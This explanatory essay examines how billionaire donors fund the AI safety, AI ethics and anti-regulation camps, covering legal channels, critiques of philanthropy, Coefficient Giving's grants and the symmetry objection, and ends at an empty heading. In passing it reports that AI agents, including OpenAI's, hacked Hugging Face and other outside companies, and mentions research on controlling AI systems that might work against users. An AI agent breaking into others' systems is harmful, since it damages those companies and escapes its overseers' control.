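# Billionaire money in the AI debate: does the objection to AI safety's donors apply to every side?

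## The three camps, their money and the idea of philanthrocapitalism

Private donors pay for a large part of the American debate over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Their money supports research institutes, advocacy groups, university centers and, increasingly, election campaigns. Many of these donors made their fortunes in technology, and some still own shares in the companies under discussion. Critics of AI safety, the field concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, say that it is compromised because a few technology billionaires pay for it. The reply, known as the symmetry objection, is that if billionaire funding discredits AI safety, it also discredits AI ethics groups and the opponents of regulation.

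Billionaires have funded organizations on both sides of the older quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warned in 2023 of a "risk of extinction" from AI, got most of its support from Open Philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Open Philanthropy is the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On the ethics side, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab together ran the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which received $26 million between 2017 and 2022. That money came from Luminate, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group, from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and from the Knight and Hewlett foundations. Anyone who holds Moskovitz's money against the Center for AI Safety needs to explain why Omidyar's and Hoffman's money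 is different. One possible difference is that the initiative had four funders, while the center relied mainly on one.

### The camps

AI safety organizations work mainly on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Well-known examples include the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015. Much of the field's money and staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has close ties to that movement. Some critics place both the movement and the organization in a wider bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL.

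AI ethics organizations work mainly on current harms: biased decisions, surveillance, damage to workers, and the power of the companies that build AI. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini did some of the field's best-known research, on racial and gender bias in facial-recognition tools. In 2020 that research helped persuade Amazon and IBM to pull back from the technology. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 to work independently of big technology companies. Its first funders were the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. The foundations' money came originally from insurance, cars, oil and a hedge fund, respectively, and only the Kapor Center's came from software.

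The accelerationist camp wants faster AI development with few legal limits. Its money comes largely from AI companies, their owners, and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. More of it goes to lobbying and elections than to research institutes. Some backers are happy to be called accelerationists, but the campaigns prefer "pro-innovation".

All three labels are contested, and many people fit none of them. A labor union that bargains over automation and an engineer who tests medical software have no obvious place in this scheme. Donors are also hard to sort. In 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy divided them into enthusiasts and skeptics, and grouped the Ford Foundation with Musk and Open Philanthropy among the skeptics, though Open Philanthropy's grantees often disagree sharply with Ford's. It treated Omidyar as a mixed case because his network funded both scientific uses of AI and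 groups that wanted to regulate it. Hoffman helped fund the ethics initiative at MIT and Harvard while betting that AI would give everyone a tutor and a medical assistant. Musk backed a call to pause AI development in 2023 and founded an AI company the same year.

### The legal channels

Most of the money moves through five legal channels. They differ in how much political activity a donor can fund through them and in how much the public can see.

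| Channel | May it lobby? | May it spend on elections? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | No, with narrow exceptions | No | An annual return that lists its grants |
| Donor-owned company (LLC) | Yes | Yes, under election law | No general list of grants |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes, within limits | No | An annual return, usually without donors' names |
| 501(c)(4) organization | Yes, without limit | Yes, if this is not its main activity | An annual return with political spending, usually without donors' names |
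| Super PAC | Lobbying is not its function | Yes, without limit, but independently of candidates | Reports that name its donors |

A private foundation is a tax-exempt charity with few sources of money, usually one donor or family. Congress limits its political activity more tightly than that of the other four. A foundation owes a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying or trying to sway a particular election, according to *Private foundation taxable expenditures* from the IRS, the US tax agency. The IRS makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research. A foundation must also pay out 5 percent of its assets each year. The Stanford political scientist Rob Reich pointed out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a foundation need not explain its grants, evaluate them or even have a website, and that fewer than one in ten have one.

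Some donors therefore prefer an ordinary company. A limited liability company (LLC) owned by the donor can make grants, buy shares in start-ups and pay lobbyists from one account. The donor gives up the immediate tax deduction for a gift to a foundation but avoids the foundation's rules. Reich thinks Omidyar, Mark Zuckerberg and Laurene Powell Jobs chose LLCs at least partly to avoid disclosure. Omidyar gave another reason in *The business of giving*, a 2006 survey for *The Economist* reprinted by Venture Philanthropy Partners. He said he had folded his foundation into Omidyar Network, which was free to invest for profit, because he saw no reason to stop at nonprofits if the aim was to make the world better. The two motives are compatible, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

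Most of the research and advocacy groups in the AI debate are public charities. Like foundations, they fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but they draw on a wider range of donors and may do some lobbying. Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress, that a charity may choose to have its lobbying limited to 20 percent of its first $500,000 of spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. Under this scale, a group that spends $2 million a year can put $250,000 into lobbying, and a group reaches the $1 million ceiling when it spends $17 million. Very few charities choose the scale. The rest are subject to a vaguer rule that lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what they do.

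The legal meaning of lobbying is also narrower than the everyday one. It covers attempts to influence legislation, but generally not nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, or talks with a government agency about matters other than legislation. So a foundation can pay for a policy report, and the report's author can testify by invitation and then advise an agency on its rules, without any of this legally counting as lobbying. Much of what critics describe as billionaires' influence on AI policy is work of this kind.

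A 501(c)(4) organization, which the law calls a social welfare organization, can lobby and campaign far more freely than a public charity. According to the IRS, it may make lobbying its primary activity and may also do some campaign work, as long as that does not become primary. It may owe tax on its campaign spending and must report its political activity. Its donors' names generally stay private, as Chung explains. The same is true of a public charity, but a charity cannot use anonymous money to help a candidate.

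Super PACs are political committees that grew out of two 2010 court cases, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*. They may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, as the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* confirms. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of the legal framework, they may not give money to candidates or parties and must spend independently of both. They must also report their donors, as the Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* describes. In principle, this makes them the most open of the five channels about where money comes from. But when a 501(c)(4) organization gives to a super PAC, the report names the organization, and the person behind it can remain undisclosed.

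One donor can use several channels at once, such as a foundation for research grants and personal checks to a super PAC. A foundation's list of grants may therefore show only part of what its founder spends on a subject. Comparisons between the camps can also miss spending, because money for research and money for elections appear in different records.

### Philanthrocapitalism and its critics

The *Economist* survey in which Omidyar explained himself also introduced the word "philanthrocapitalism". Its author, the journalist Matthew Bishop, used it for giving by the very rich that applies business methods and the donor's own strategy to public problems. Donors would act like investors and put their money where it brought the greatest "social return". Social entrepreneurs would give them something to invest in, and they would need the kinds of advisers and research houses that serve other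 capital markets. Because governments dislike risk, donors could pay for the first trials of a new service and governments could take over whatever worked. Bishop acknowledged that measuring the results was still more of an art than a science.

He and Michael Green, a British civil servant, expanded the idea in a 2008 book, *Philanthrocapitalism: How the Rich Can Save the World*. They expected donors to go into politics. They told the interviewer Caroline Hartnell that even a great fortune is small next to a government's budget, so a donor who wants large effects has to change policy. Hartnell objected that benevolent billionaires would still hold a lot of unaccountable power. Bishop granted that politics was becoming somewhat more plutocratic and proposed a "new social contract", under which the rich would earn their money fairly, pay their taxes, give generously and be open about it, and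 the public would help them to give well. In Alliance magazine the same year, he argued that the rich had often answered the needs of the poor better than the state had, and cited William Wilberforce's campaign against the slave trade. The argument is respectable, but the contract included no means of enforcement, so a billionaire who ignored it would face little more than public anger.

Michael Edwards published his critique, *Just Another Emperor?*, in March 2008, months before the book it criticised came out, according to Philanthropy Impact's review, *Philanthrocapitalism*. Edwards was then a director at the Ford Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so an early attack on the new big philanthropy came from someone who worked in the older kind.

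Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, examined the largest case in *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015), a study of the Gates Foundation. Times Higher Education's *The perils of ‘philanthrocapitalism’* (2015) reports her main findings. The foundation supplied about a tenth of the World Health Organization's budget, and McGoey cited studies in which voluntary contributions to the organization matched the burden of disease far less closely than member states' dues did. She was angriest about charitable money that went to profitable companies, such as a grant toward Vodafone's mobile banking system in East Africa. She picked Gates because he was the hardest case, a donor whom the political left admired. She argued that people who cheer when a foundation they like does as it pleases have no standing to complain when one they dislike does the same, and that the rules must bind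 funders of every ideology. Her argument, made years before the quarrel over AI, is close to the symmetry objection, though she used it to call for more scrutiny of all funders and not to excuse any of them.

The journalist Anand Giridharadas made the moral case in a 2015 speech to the Action Forum of the Aspen Institute, a forum for business and political leaders where he was a fellow. In the speech, which the institute recorded, he said that the winners of the age are constantly urged to do more good but never told to do less harm. He compared their giving to medieval indulgences, in a passage that Philanthropy Daily reproduced. He developed the argument in his book *Winners Take All*, and told Worth that putting people who gain from the present order in charge of changing it will produce "change lite".

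Reich's *Just Giving* (2018) moved the discussion from donors' characters to the laws that favor donors. He told the Stanford News Service, in *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy*, that big philanthropy is an exercise of power, and that in a democracy power calls for scrutiny, not gratitude. Voters can remove a politician and customers can leave a company, but a foundation has only applicants, who have every reason to flatter it. Taxpayers also bear part of the cost of donations. Reich gives an example in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in which two people each give $1,000 to the same food bank under the 2017 tax rates. The gift costs the poorer donor $850 after tax and the richer one $610.

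Reich would keep foundations. Because nobody can vote them out or drive them out of business, they can back risky experiments that pay off decades later, if at all. He calls this the discovery argument. Governments can then decide whether to adopt the good experiments, as towns did when they took over the running costs of Andrew Carnegie's libraries. AI safety and AI ethics donors could both claim this defense for the years when few governments paid attention to either subject. It fits less well when a donor's money goes straight into elections, because the donor is then trying to choose the officials who decide which experiments to adopt.

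A reviewer for Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association, complained in *Plutocrats or Pluralists?* that Reich asserted much and supported little. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) parodied his argument by replacing donors with authors, so that scholarly books such as *Just Giving* became an unaccountable and perpetual exercise of power. The parody works against the objection that donors and foundations influence public life without being elected, since the same is true of writers, newspapers and churches. It is less effective against the rest of Reich's case, because donors can pay the salaries of the people they influence, which authors usually do not.

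By the time the argument reached AI, "philanthrocapitalism" had become mostly a term of criticism. The Social Progress Imperative's *The Promise and Peril of Philanthrocapitalism* (2025) introduces a podcast in which Bishop and Green ask whether the idea has delivered and debate whether Musk counts as an example. Bishop, who coined the term, describes how far his optimism has faded. In 2026 the blogger John McIntire attacked a forecast that AI fortunes would soon yield some $50 billion a year for philanthropy. He thought the figure was imaginary and the prospect was bad, because researchers would learn to propose whatever pleased the people handing out the money.

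### Five claims to test

Critics of billionaire funding repeatedly make five claims: donors set the agenda, donors gain financially, a few donors dominate, recipients censor themselves, and nobody can vote the donors out. One of these claims may apply to an organization without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Agenda setting means influence over which questions people study or campaign on, as distinct from which answers they give. Shared views between grantees and donors are weak evidence of it, because donors look for people who already agree with them. Timing is better evidence. If groups take up a subject after a funder announces an interest in it, and drop it when the funder leaves, the funder is setting the agenda. If the same people worked on the same questions before the money came, the donor has amplified an agenda they already had. That still matters, because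 the donor's choices determine which of many sincere researchers can afford to hire.

The charge of financial gain is that a donor profits from what the grantees achieve. Supporting it requires knowing what the donor owns, which policies the grantees press for, and whether those policies would raise the value of the donor's holdings. It is evidence against the charge if the donor has sold the relevant shares, or if the grantees campaign for rules that would cost the donor money. Giridharadas's broader version, that the rich gain from any reform that leaves them rich, is much harder to test. It may be true, but it applies equally to every wealthy donor in the debate, so it can't be used to distinguish between the camps.

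The main way to tell whether a few donors dominate a field is to measure the share of its money that comes from its largest funder or its largest five, and to count the groups that could survive if one of those funders left. A wide spread of independent funders would be evidence against dominance. However, several foundations with similar boards and tastes may behave like one donor, and the figures can omit money that moves through LLCs and 501(c)(4) organizations.

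Self-censorship is the hardest to establish, because the evidence would be things that people did not say. McGoey met global health researchers who feared a funding blacklist if they criticized the Gates Foundation, and one conference delegate warned her that she would never get funding again. Some called it the "Bill Chill Effect", according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Yet Times Higher Education noted little evidence that anyone had ever been blacklisted. Fear can silence people without a blacklist, so her interviews are some evidence, but they don't show how often fear changed what anyone published. Better evidence would be anonymous surveys, drafts that changed after a funder saw them, or grants that ended after criticism. Grantees who criticize a funder in public and keep their grants are evidence on the other side. There are a few similar examples among philanthropy's own critics. Edwards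 wrote against philanthrocapitalism while the Ford Foundation employed him, and Reich held a Stanford post named after Marc and Laura Andreessen when *Just Giving* came out. But a tenured professor can speak more freely than a small nonprofit with one grant to renew, and anyone whom a funder did silence would not appear among these examples.

Nobody can vote out a private donor in any of the three camps, so that fact alone doesn't distinguish them. Donors can differ, though, in what other checks they face. A board independent of the donor, a closing date for the fund, published reasons for grants and outside review would each weaken the complaint, while a donor who controls the money alone and in private would strengthen it. It also matters who makes the final decision. Elected officials can ignore a study that a foundation pays for. When a super PAC spends millions against a legislator who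 wrote an AI bill, voters still choose, but other legislators may hesitate to support the next bill.

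## The case that AI safety's donors are a special problem

### The charge from the left

Timnit Gebru made the best-known version of the charge in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed a few weeks earlier, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Reporters were covering the scandal, but Gebru thought the movement's influence on AI research deserved more attention.

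Gebru's argument starts from the belief of many effective altruists that the world's most pressing problem was to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, from wiping out humanity. Billionaires including Musk, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn committed large sums to the problem. The movement founded and funded institutes, companies, think tanks and university groups. "Research priorities follow the funding," Gebru wrote, and she argued that the field therefore pursued a far-off utopia while existing products kept harming marginalized people. One of her examples shows how such money might attract researchers. Bankman-Fried's charity was sponsoring an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. She had never seen an award of that size in any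 academic field.

Gebru also accused the donors of helping to build the technology they feared. Musk and the investor Peter Thiel were among the backers who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, so that AGI would benefit everyone. OpenAI's GPT-3 then set off a race to build ever larger language models. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as a safety company, and by Gebru's account it got most of its early funding from effective altruist billionaires. This part of her case has held up well, since donors who worried about AI did help start two of the companies that now lead the industry. It is less clear that they caused the race. Gebru's own example of a reckless release is Galactica, a science model that Meta could fund without philanthropists.

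Gebru was complaining mainly about an ideology with very rich adherents, and her complaint would stand even if no donor ever made a dollar from AI. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum slightly misread her in objecting that she had mistaken safety research for a front for investors' financial interests.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the point in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They gave the name TESCREAL to a bundle of seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority. The bundle is meant to explain why some of the same rich people fund both companies that build AGI and groups that warn about it. In their view, both the companies and the groups expect AGI to decide humanity's future, so funding the warnings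 doesn't amount to opposing the companies. This claim is hard to test, because a donor who funds an AI company and a donor who funds a campaign to stop AI companies both seem to count in its favor.

In 2026 the left's version turned to the money that AI companies' staff would soon be able to give away. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic basically an effective altruist organization and warned that its first sale of shares on the stock market (its initial public offering, or IPO) would bring the movement billions of dollars. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* in The New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Giridharadas makes a similar argument about elite giving in general.

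### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, Politico examined how donors' money reached lawmakers in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Through Horizon, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, which a 1970 law allows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was planning a licensing system for advanced AI and had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

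Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. It gave think tanks far more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $97 million in two grants and got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. The RAND Corporation received more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend as its chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. That September Matheny became a trustee of Anthropic. Meanwhile Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, was e-mailing a detailed plan for AI licensing, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the draft wasn't final.

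The critics whom Politico interviewed had different worries. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that only a few companies could meet the terms of a license, and that these would include OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, expected Congress to give AI one burst of attention and then move on, and he didn't want that attention to go to what he called science fiction. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest and thought fellows should stay away from any subject on which their funder wants a particular policy.

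Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said that the program had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said that the program valued ideological diversity. RAND and CSET said that funders had no say over their conclusions. The offices of Blumenthal and Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators working with Schumer on AI, said that the senators made their own decisions.

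Levine also disputed Raji's point about licensing. He wrote that the rules would cover only the most powerful models, so they would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Many experts disagreed with him. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners", which would have been odd if Anthropic expected to benefit from licensing.

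Politico documented access much better than influence. It established that one funder was paying many of the people lawmakers turned to for advice. It didn't identify any clause that a fellow had slipped into a bill, or any rule on bias that Congress had dropped because of a fellow. The closest thing to evidence of an effect was Senator Mitt Romney's remark that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Still, one of the critics' demands doesn't depend on proof of influence. David Skaggs, a former chairman of the congressional ethics office's board, wanted full disclosure of who backs each fellow, and it's hard to see a good argument against that.

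### The charge from industry and the right

Two years later the AI industry began asking about the donors as well. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the company's use of subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, against nonprofits that had criticized it. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Musk was suing OpenAI for straying from its nonprofit mission, and that several groups had also opposed its plan to restructure. Kwon said this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that had filed a brief on Musk's side, and six other groups, asking about their dealings with Musk and with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. It also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill.

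Encode's brief was a fair reason to ask a question. But Kwon offered no evidence for the suspicion, and people who worry about AI had their own reasons to dislike the restructuring. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff that much of the field is highly critical of Musk's own AI company. Many other nonprofit leaders would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

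In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was frightening people into supporting rules that would overwhelm small competitors with paperwork. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that in November Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. As evidence that their "propaganda money" had worked, he cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

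Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction from AI. She traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. The sum includes money for studying the danger as well as for warning about it, so it's a poor measure of propaganda. Earlier, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she had complained that the movement recruited people with malaria nets and then led them toward AI risk. She quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the danger of AI, who wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only as a way to bring more people into "the actual plot". Some of the movement's leaders clearly saw poverty as a way to draw people in. But it's a stretch to call this concealment by the main donor, since Open Philanthropy made AI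 safety a priority in 2016 and published its grants.

Sacks's comparison of polls is weak evidence, because China and the United States differ in press freedom, economic history and much else, and he offered nothing to connect the gap to any grant. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. That was a good reply in 2025, but it is weaker now because Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then AI agents had hacked several outside companies and the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, either of which could have frightened people without any help from donors.

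Those calls for a slowdown provoked the administration. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September 2026. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The administration says it worries that slower development would let China win.

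A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then went around the White House, and Curi and Caputo obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and described an "Anthropic knot" made up of the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and her husband, who once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. The husband is Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy. Both Amodeis say they aren't effective altruists. Politico had listed the same family ties three years earlier to support nearly the opposite accusation.

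### Helping the companies or strangling them

Gebru and Raji argue that the donors help AI companies, because the donors paid to start those companies and favor rules that would protect the biggest ones. Sacks and the Pentagon argue that the same donors would restrict the industry and let China take the lead.

Both can be partly right. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, while later grants went to researchers who wanted the government to restrict such companies. So the donors may have helped the industry at first and hindered it later. A single rule can also do both. A license that cost every developer $50 million would slow the whole industry, but the largest companies might still welcome it because it would keep out rivals who couldn't pay. Sacks makes this argument when he alleges regulatory capture, and he and Raji agree on it.

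The argument fits the licensing proposals of 2023 fairly well. It fits SB 53 badly, even though Sacks was attacking Anthropic soon after California passed the law with the company's support. SB 53 requires safety reports from large AI companies, so it puts little burden on small start-ups. OpenAI, which should have benefited from the law if the argument were right, lobbied against it.

The two versions conflict on one point. The critics Politico cited predicted that talk of extinction would divert lawmakers from rules that bind companies now, while the administration complains that such talk leads to too many rules. So far the prediction looks doubtful. California passed a chatbot law at about the same time as SB 53, so concern about severe risks evidently didn't take up all of its legislators' attention. Congress has less time to spare, so the prediction may still come true there.

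None of this clears the donors, because a few people can have too much influence over a public debate even if their critics disagree about which way they are pushing it.

### The size and sources of the money

Both versions correctly assume that a lot of money comes from very few people. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users, is due to get more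 than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology, is due to get $68 million over three years.

Critics can also cite Coefficient Giving's own description of how it makes these decisions. If its staff think an organization should exist and it doesn't, they consider it part of their job to help create it. They encourage grantees to come back with bigger plans. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and a $10 million grant to start an institute for mathematicians went through 12 days after the first conversation. This is agenda setting, and Coefficient Giving does it openly and with evident pride. It is also how one would want a funder to act if it believes there's little time left.

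Rough public estimates for eleven of the field's grantmakers add up to about $550 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving supplied around 70 percent of that. If the funders' plans for 2026 hold, the total will be nearly $1.8 billion and Coefficient Giving's share will fall below 60 percent. The estimates count some money twice and leave out governments' and AI companies' own spending on safety. Even so, very few fields of research depend this much on one funder.

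Most of that source's money still comes from one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that over $200 million of that came from other donors, so the couple gave roughly 80%.

The next wave of money will come largely from shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares, but many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their stock until the spring. The company plans to put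 another 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the IPO valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, though Anthropic makes political donations separately. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's board, holds shares worth about $130 billion.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, and global health and animal welfare groups hope for a large share. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the two companies' IPOs would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away four or five times as much as the Gates Foundation does. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, used her model in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion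 philanthropy boom*, an interview with Smith (2026), but said he had "basically no idea" how large his own organization would become.

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) concluded from these numbers that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A research group that found a serious flaw in Anthropic's models might lower the value of the shares that would fund its next grant. This problem hardly existed when Gebru wrote in 2022, because AI safety's main donors had made their fortunes from Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency, so her side's charge is now stronger on this point.

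### The safety side's answers

Adelstein told Roytburg that even AI developers put the chance of extinction at a few percent, and that the agreement of some wealthy people isn't an argument against it. This is logically correct, and it refutes Sacks's suggestion that the fear must be false because someone paid to spread it. But it doesn't address Gebru's point that some questions go unstudied because nobody rich cares about them.

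Levine responded to the charge of greed in 2023 by saying that neither the funders nor the grantees were after money, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Pollard notes that Moskovitz and his wife have since moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally.

Berger's main argument is that somebody had to pay for AI safety work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate. Berger told Smith that Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. Berger also argued that governments have set up safety institutes but have trouble keeping staff, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Zwetsloot had made a similar case for the Horizon fellows. He said that Congress ought to have its own experts,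 partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it, and that he hoped it would one day not need his fellows. This is probably the field's best answer. It explains why private money came in, but not why so much of it should come from one household.

Berger also thinks that events have proved the early grants right and that his colleagues predicted years ago what is happening now. He has a point, because Coefficient Giving was funding work on AI systems that might escape control when most foundations found the subject strange, and agents that break into other companies' computers are no longer hypothetical. A good forecast is a strong defense against the charge of spreading propaganda, but a weaker one against the charge that nobody can vote the donors out, since donors who are right about AI can still be wrong about other issues.

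Berger has a separate reply to that charge. He told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters and no paying customers. This is close to Reich's discovery argument, and it works well for research but less well for fellows who help write laws, since a law is supposed to have majority support.

Leaders of effective altruism object that critics treat the whole movement as an AI campaign. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that for many years global health has received much more money than AI. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figures are consistent with this, since its AI commitments were about a third of all the money it directed that year. But it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026, when its total giving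 should reach about $2 billion. If those two figures are comparable, AI now takes around half, and Robinson's answer is becoming outdated.

Berger doesn't expect the concentration to last either. Pollard quotes him as saying that there is plenty of room for other funders and that he does not foresee "an overwhelmingly dominant role" for Coefficient Giving. More donors would help a group that had fallen out with one of them, though less so if most of the new ones held shares in the same two companies.

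## The reply that every side has billionaires behind it

Defenders of AI safety also answer that their critics have rich backers too. Timnit Gebru's institute opened with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations. David Sacks, who blamed billionaires for Americans' distrust of AI, is a venture capitalist, and other venture capitalists pay for campaigns against AI regulation. If support from a large fortune discredits a cause, it discredits all of these causes.

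People usually make this symmetry objection in a sentence or two, as a retort. In full it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If money from very rich donors is enough to discredit one group in the AI debate, it is enough to discredit any group that takes such money.
2. AI safety organizations take money from very rich donors.
3. AI ethics organizations and campaigns against AI regulation take it too.
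4. So if such money is enough to discredit AI safety organizations, it is enough to discredit AI ethics organizations and campaigns against regulation.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The claims about who takes the money seem well supported. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorts AI politics into six factions, lists who funds each, and finds that three of them spent heavily on the 2026 midterms: the tech right, AI safety, and a group she calls AI populists. Innovation Council Action, a group with Sacks's blessing, planned to spend over $100 million, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Three weeks before the midterms, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that AI safety's super PACs had become a major funding force.

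The reply is weakened by the ambiguity of "very rich donors". The phrase could mean only living billionaires such as Pierre Omidyar, who has opinions about technology and can change his mind about a grant, or it could also include fortunes left by people like Henry Ford, who died in 1947. If it means only living billionaires, it excludes much of the money behind AI ethics, and it's no longer clear that every side depends on such donors. If it includes every large private fortune, the claim about every side holds, but the demand for consistency is less convincing because it requires treating an old endowment with a professional staff the same as a check from an investor who owns shares in the industry. The broader meaning is still the better choice, since critics of philanthropy such as Rob Reich object to old endowments as well.

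The conclusion is also only conditional, so it leaves open whether donors' money discredits anybody. Some people infer that the critics are hypocrites, some that such money discredits nobody, and some that every side deserves the same scrutiny. Dismissing all three camps in the AI debate would be just as consistent with the conclusion.

### Are the critics hypocrites?

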